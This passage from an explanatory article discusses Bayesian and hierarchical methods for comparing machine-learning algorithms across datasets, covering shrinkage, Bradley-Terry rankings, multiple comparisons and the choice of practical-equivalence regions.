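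Because the datasets share a distribution, each one affects the estimates for the others. If the shared distribution were normal with known parameters, the estimate for dataset i would be

wᵢ x̄ᵢ + (1 − wᵢ) μ₀, where wᵢ = σ₀² / (σ₀² + SEᵢ²).

Suppose that μ₀ is 0.5 points, σ₀ is 1 point, and B leads by 3 points on some dataset. If the standard error there is 0.5 points, the estimate becomes 2.5 points. If the standard error is 2 points, the estimate drops to 1.0, because a lead measured so imprecisely is probably mostly luck. Statisticians call this pull toward μ₀ shrinkage, or partial pooling.

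For naive Bayes against averaged one-dependence estimators (AODE), Wilcoxon's test on the 54 mean differences gives p = 0.000001. The Bayesian tests favour AODE less strongly. A Bayesian signed-rank test, which uses only the mean difference on each dataset, gives a 90 per cent probability that AODE is practically better and a 10 per cent probability that the two are equivalent. In the table published by Benavoli and colleagues, the hierarchical model gives 72 and 28 per cent, and the 72 per cent is well below their threshold. Their text, however, says that AODE is better in "almost 100%" of cases.

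These percentages are also easy to misread. The procedure draws 4,000 plausible sets of values for μ₀, σ₀ and ν. For each set, it calculates the probability of each of the three outcomes on a new dataset. The table reports the percentage of sets in which each outcome is the most likely. If every set gave AODE a 45 per cent chance of a practical win, equivalence 35 per cent and naive Bayes 20 per cent, the table would show 100 per cent for AODE. Williams averages the probabilities instead, which would give 45 per cent. His figure is the right one for predicting the next dataset.

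Two reasonable Bayesian models can lead to different conclusions from the same results. The Bayesian signed-rank test gives a 91 per cent probability that AODE is practically better than J48, a decision-tree method. The hierarchical model puts that probability at 46 per cent, and the probability that the two are practically equivalent at 51 per cent. Benavoli and colleagues prefer the hierarchical model because it accounts for how precisely the difference is measured on each dataset. Like a test on ranks, it would still not account for chance effects from a single pretraining run that affected the results on every dataset.

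#### Right-or-wrong answers on eleven tasks

Williams built a similar model for right-or-wrong answers and applied it to a graph neural network and a large language model. Their task was to tell natural sentences that mix two languages from altered versions, for 11 pairs of languages. As in McNemar's test, only the items on which the models disagree count. If the language model wins n₁ of these and the graph network wins n₂, the posterior for φ, the language model's true share of wins, is

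φ ~ Beta(1 + n₁, 1 + n₂).

Williams treats shares of disagreements won between roughly 0.45 and 0.55 as practically equivalent. For Turkish and English, the language model won 64 disagreements to 30, and the probability that it is practically better is 99.6 per cent. For Danish and English, the graph network won 198 to 159. McNemar's test gives p = 0.045, but the posterior probability is 57 per cent that the graph network is practically better and 43 per cent that the two are practically equivalent.

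The hierarchical version assumes that the 11 values of φ come from a common distribution and predicts the value for a new language pair. It gives a probability of 74 per cent for equivalence, 21 per cent for the language model and 5 per cent for the graph network, so this comparison is undecided too.

The region covers larger differences in accuracy than it appears to. In Danish and English, the models disagreed on 357 of 1,000 items, so a share of 0.45 corresponds to a gap of 36 items, or 3.6 percentage points of accuracy, which many researchers would consider a substantial improvement.

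### Ranking many methods from their wins

Wainer (2022), in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, ranks all the methods in one model. The Bradley-Terry model is a way of rating players from the results of their matches. Here the players are methods and each dataset is a match. Method i has an ability βᵢ and beats method j with probability

Pᵢⱼ = exp(βᵢ) / (exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ)).

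If i wins Wᵢⱼ of its Nᵢⱼ matches against j, the Bayesian version is

Wᵢⱼ ~ Binomial(Nᵢⱼ, Pᵢⱼ)

βᵢ ~ Normal(0, σ)

σ ~ LogNormal(0, 0.5).

The shared normal distribution shrinks the abilities towards each other. The model uses only wins, so it works with any performance measure and can handle missing results. Wainer treats two methods as equivalent when Pᵢⱼ is between 0.45 and 0.55.

One example compares five classifiers on 20 datasets. The table shows the results for XGBoost, which ranks first. Each tie counts as half a win for both sides, rounded up, so the totals can exceed 20.

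| XGBoost against | Wins and losses | Estimated chance of a win | Probability XGBoost is better (%) | Probability of equivalence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 10–11 | 0.51 | 56 | 49 |
| Support vector machine | 12–9 | 0.56 | 82 | 37 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 15–6 | 0.72 | 100 | 1 |
| Decision tree | 19–2 | 0.83 | 100 | 0 |

XGBoost ranks above LightGBM despite losing to it, because it did slightly better against the other methods. The relative ranking of two methods therefore depends on which other methods are compared. Benavoli and colleagues made the same complaint about mean ranks.

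The model also seems to count the same evidence more than once. Five scores on one dataset produce ten pairwise results, which the binomial formula treats as ten separate matches. With 16 methods, there are 120 matches per dataset. This may explain a result that surprised Wainer. When he compared three methods on 20 datasets, adding the other 13 methods to the model reduced its uncertainty about the original three. Adding methods has the opposite effect under corrections such as Holm's.

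Wainer checked the model's predictions on new datasets and found it overconfident. In experiments with five methods and 20 datasets, only 39 to 44 per cent of the observed win rates fell inside the model's 90 per cent intervals. Part of the shortfall arises because each win rate came from only ten new datasets and so had a standard deviation of about 0.15 from chance alone, which the intervals do not allow for.

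In the same experiments, the model found every difference among 100 pairs that Demšar's procedure found, plus 40 more. Wainer concludes that the model is stronger. But some of the 40 may be false, because the model is overconfident and nobody knows which of them are real.

### Whether multilevel models replace corrections

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that a good enough model makes corrections unnecessary. They rarely believe that an effect is exactly zero, so they worry less about Type I errors than about getting an effect's sign wrong (a Type S error) or badly misjudging its size (a Type M error). Bonferroni's correction widens the intervals but leaves the estimates unchanged, whereas a multilevel (hierarchical) model moves the estimates towards each other, the least certain ones furthest.

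Gelman (2016), in *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem*, tested the idea by simulating a million comparisons. He drew the true effects from a normal distribution centred on zero and added noise with a standard deviation of 1. A comparison counts as a "claim" when its 95 per cent interval excludes zero. The last two columns ignore signs.

| Spread of true effects | Prior | Claims (%) | Claims with wrong sign (%) | Average estimate in claims | Average true effect in claims |
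|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Flat | 7.4 | 13.9 | 2.45 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | Correct | 0.006 | 3.2 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 1 | Flat | 15.8 | 3.9 | 2.64 | 1.34 |
| 1 | Correct | 4.6 | 1.0 | 1.68 | 1.69 |

With the correct prior, claims are rarer, but the estimates behind them are about the right size, even though they are the most extreme of a million results. With a flat prior, the intervals and errors are the same as the classical ones. Cook points out in *Multiple comparisons* that the solution comes from the hierarchical model, not from being Bayesian.

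Benavoli and colleagues and Williams both cite the argument, but their tests on a single dataset analyse each pair of methods separately with a flat prior, which does not shrink the estimated differences. If ten methods are equally good, then in about 63 per cent of experiments at least one of the 45 posteriors will give a probability above 97.5 per cent that one method is better than the other. Uncorrected t-tests produce false findings at the same rate.

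Bayesian comparisons also rely on the region of practical equivalence to prevent false alarms. How well this works depends on the region's width relative to the standard error. In the cross-validation example, with a region of ±1 point, a method must lead by about 1.9 points, or 3.6 standard errors, before the researcher can conclude that it is practically better. If the corrected standard error is right, equally good methods produce a lead that large in about one comparison in 2,000, and the chance of at least one such lead among 45 pairs is at most about 2 per cent. Williams's default would set the region to ±0.15 points. A lead of just over one point would then be enough, and equally good methods would produce such a lead in about 5 per cent of comparisons, so the region would offer almost no protection.

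#### Shrinking four methods towards each other

A multilevel model over the methods would add the missing shrinkage. In the earlier example of four methods (W, X, Y and Z) with eight runs each, the four average accuracies have a variance of 0.097. Run-to-run noise accounts for 0.4²/8 = 0.020 of this, which leaves 0.077 for real differences between the methods. The model would therefore move each average towards the overall mean, leaving it at 0.077/0.097, or about 79 per cent, of its original distance.

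The difference between W and Z shrinks from 0.63 to 0.50 points, and the standard error of each difference falls from 0.20 to 0.18. Three of the six intervals now exclude zero, whereas four differences were significant in the uncorrected tests and two under Holm's procedure. The difference between X and Y was significant in the uncorrected tests, but its interval now includes zero. If run-to-run noise could explain all the variation among the four averages, the estimated differences would all have shrunk to about zero.

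This calculation is rough, because four methods are too few to estimate well how much methods vary in general. A full analysis would average over the plausible values of that variation. The model also assumes that the methods' true accuracies are like draws from one distribution. If a researcher enters nine near-identical variants of an old method and one method that is really better, the model may pull the better method's estimated accuracy too far towards the rest.

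Ogle and colleagues (2019), writing for ecologists, say that hierarchical Bayesian analysis still lacks a clear procedure for multiple comparisons. Gelman (2017) advises analysing all the comparisons in one hierarchical model rather than selecting a few and adjusting their p-values. But a model can't include comparisons that nobody recorded. *The garden of forking paths*, by Gelman and Loken, concerns comparisons that researchers could have made without deliberately searching for a result. *Gelman recognizes his error-statistical (Bayesian) foundations* (2014) quotes Gelman's admission that he now spends "lots of time worrying about multiple comparisons".

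### Regions, priors and error rates

Critics of Bayesian comparison object that the answer depends on choices the data can't settle. The choice of region often matters most. The table shows the cross-validation example again, with the corrected standard error and four regions.

| Region (points) | A practically better (%) | Equivalent (%) | B practically better (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.15 | 11 | 14 | 75 |
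| ±0.5 | 3 | 47 | 50 |
| ±1 | 0.2 | 83 | 17 |
| ±1.4 | 0 | 96 | 4 |

A researcher who saw the scores first could choose ±1.4 points and declare the methods equivalent. Wainer adds that a one-point gain means little at 79 per cent accuracy but a great deal at 98 per cent, where it would halve the errors. His own region of 0.45 to 0.55 avoids that problem, but he admits its limits are somewhat arbitrary. The region also ignores how large the wins are, so he suggests counting a lead on a dataset as a tie if it is less than 0.4 standard deviations of the scores across folds.

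Defenders of the region of practical equivalence can reply that someone has to decide which differences matter, and that using a significance test only makes that decision less visible. Researchers can fix the region before the experiment and publish the whole posterior so that readers can apply a different region.

The prior usually matters less when there is plenty of data. The Bayesian signed-rank test expresses its prior as one imaginary dataset. When Benavoli and colleagues moved this dataset from one extreme to the other, the probability that AODE is practically better than naive Bayes ranged only from 88.8 to 90.4 per cent. The probability that hidden naive Bayes is practically better than the modified decision tree also varied little, from 94.4 to 96.1 per cent, but the choice of prior determined whether it passed a 95 per cent threshold. These comparisons used 54 datasets. With only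 five, the imaginary dataset would carry much more weight.

The lack of a guaranteed error rate is a more serious objection. Bayesian probabilities are calibrated only on average over the prior, and only if the prior and the model of the data are correct. A flat prior avoids part of the problem, because it gives the posterior interval for a single comparison the same coverage as the classical interval. But it also keeps the classical weaknesses, including the same inflated error rate that repeated checking causes with p-values. Someone who checks a flat-prior posterior 20 times, and stops once either method has a 97.5 per cent probability of being better, will wrongly favour one of two equal methods about 25 per cent of the time. Benavoli and colleagues count it as an advantage that a posterior does not depend on when the researcher meant to stop, but this does not prevent these errors.

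Gelman replies that he does care how his estimates would behave over repeated experiments, but doesn't want to judge them by assuming effects of exactly zero. Researchers who want an error rate anyway can split many runs of one method into two groups, as Reimers and Gurevych did, and count how often the whole Bayesian procedure prefers one group to the other.
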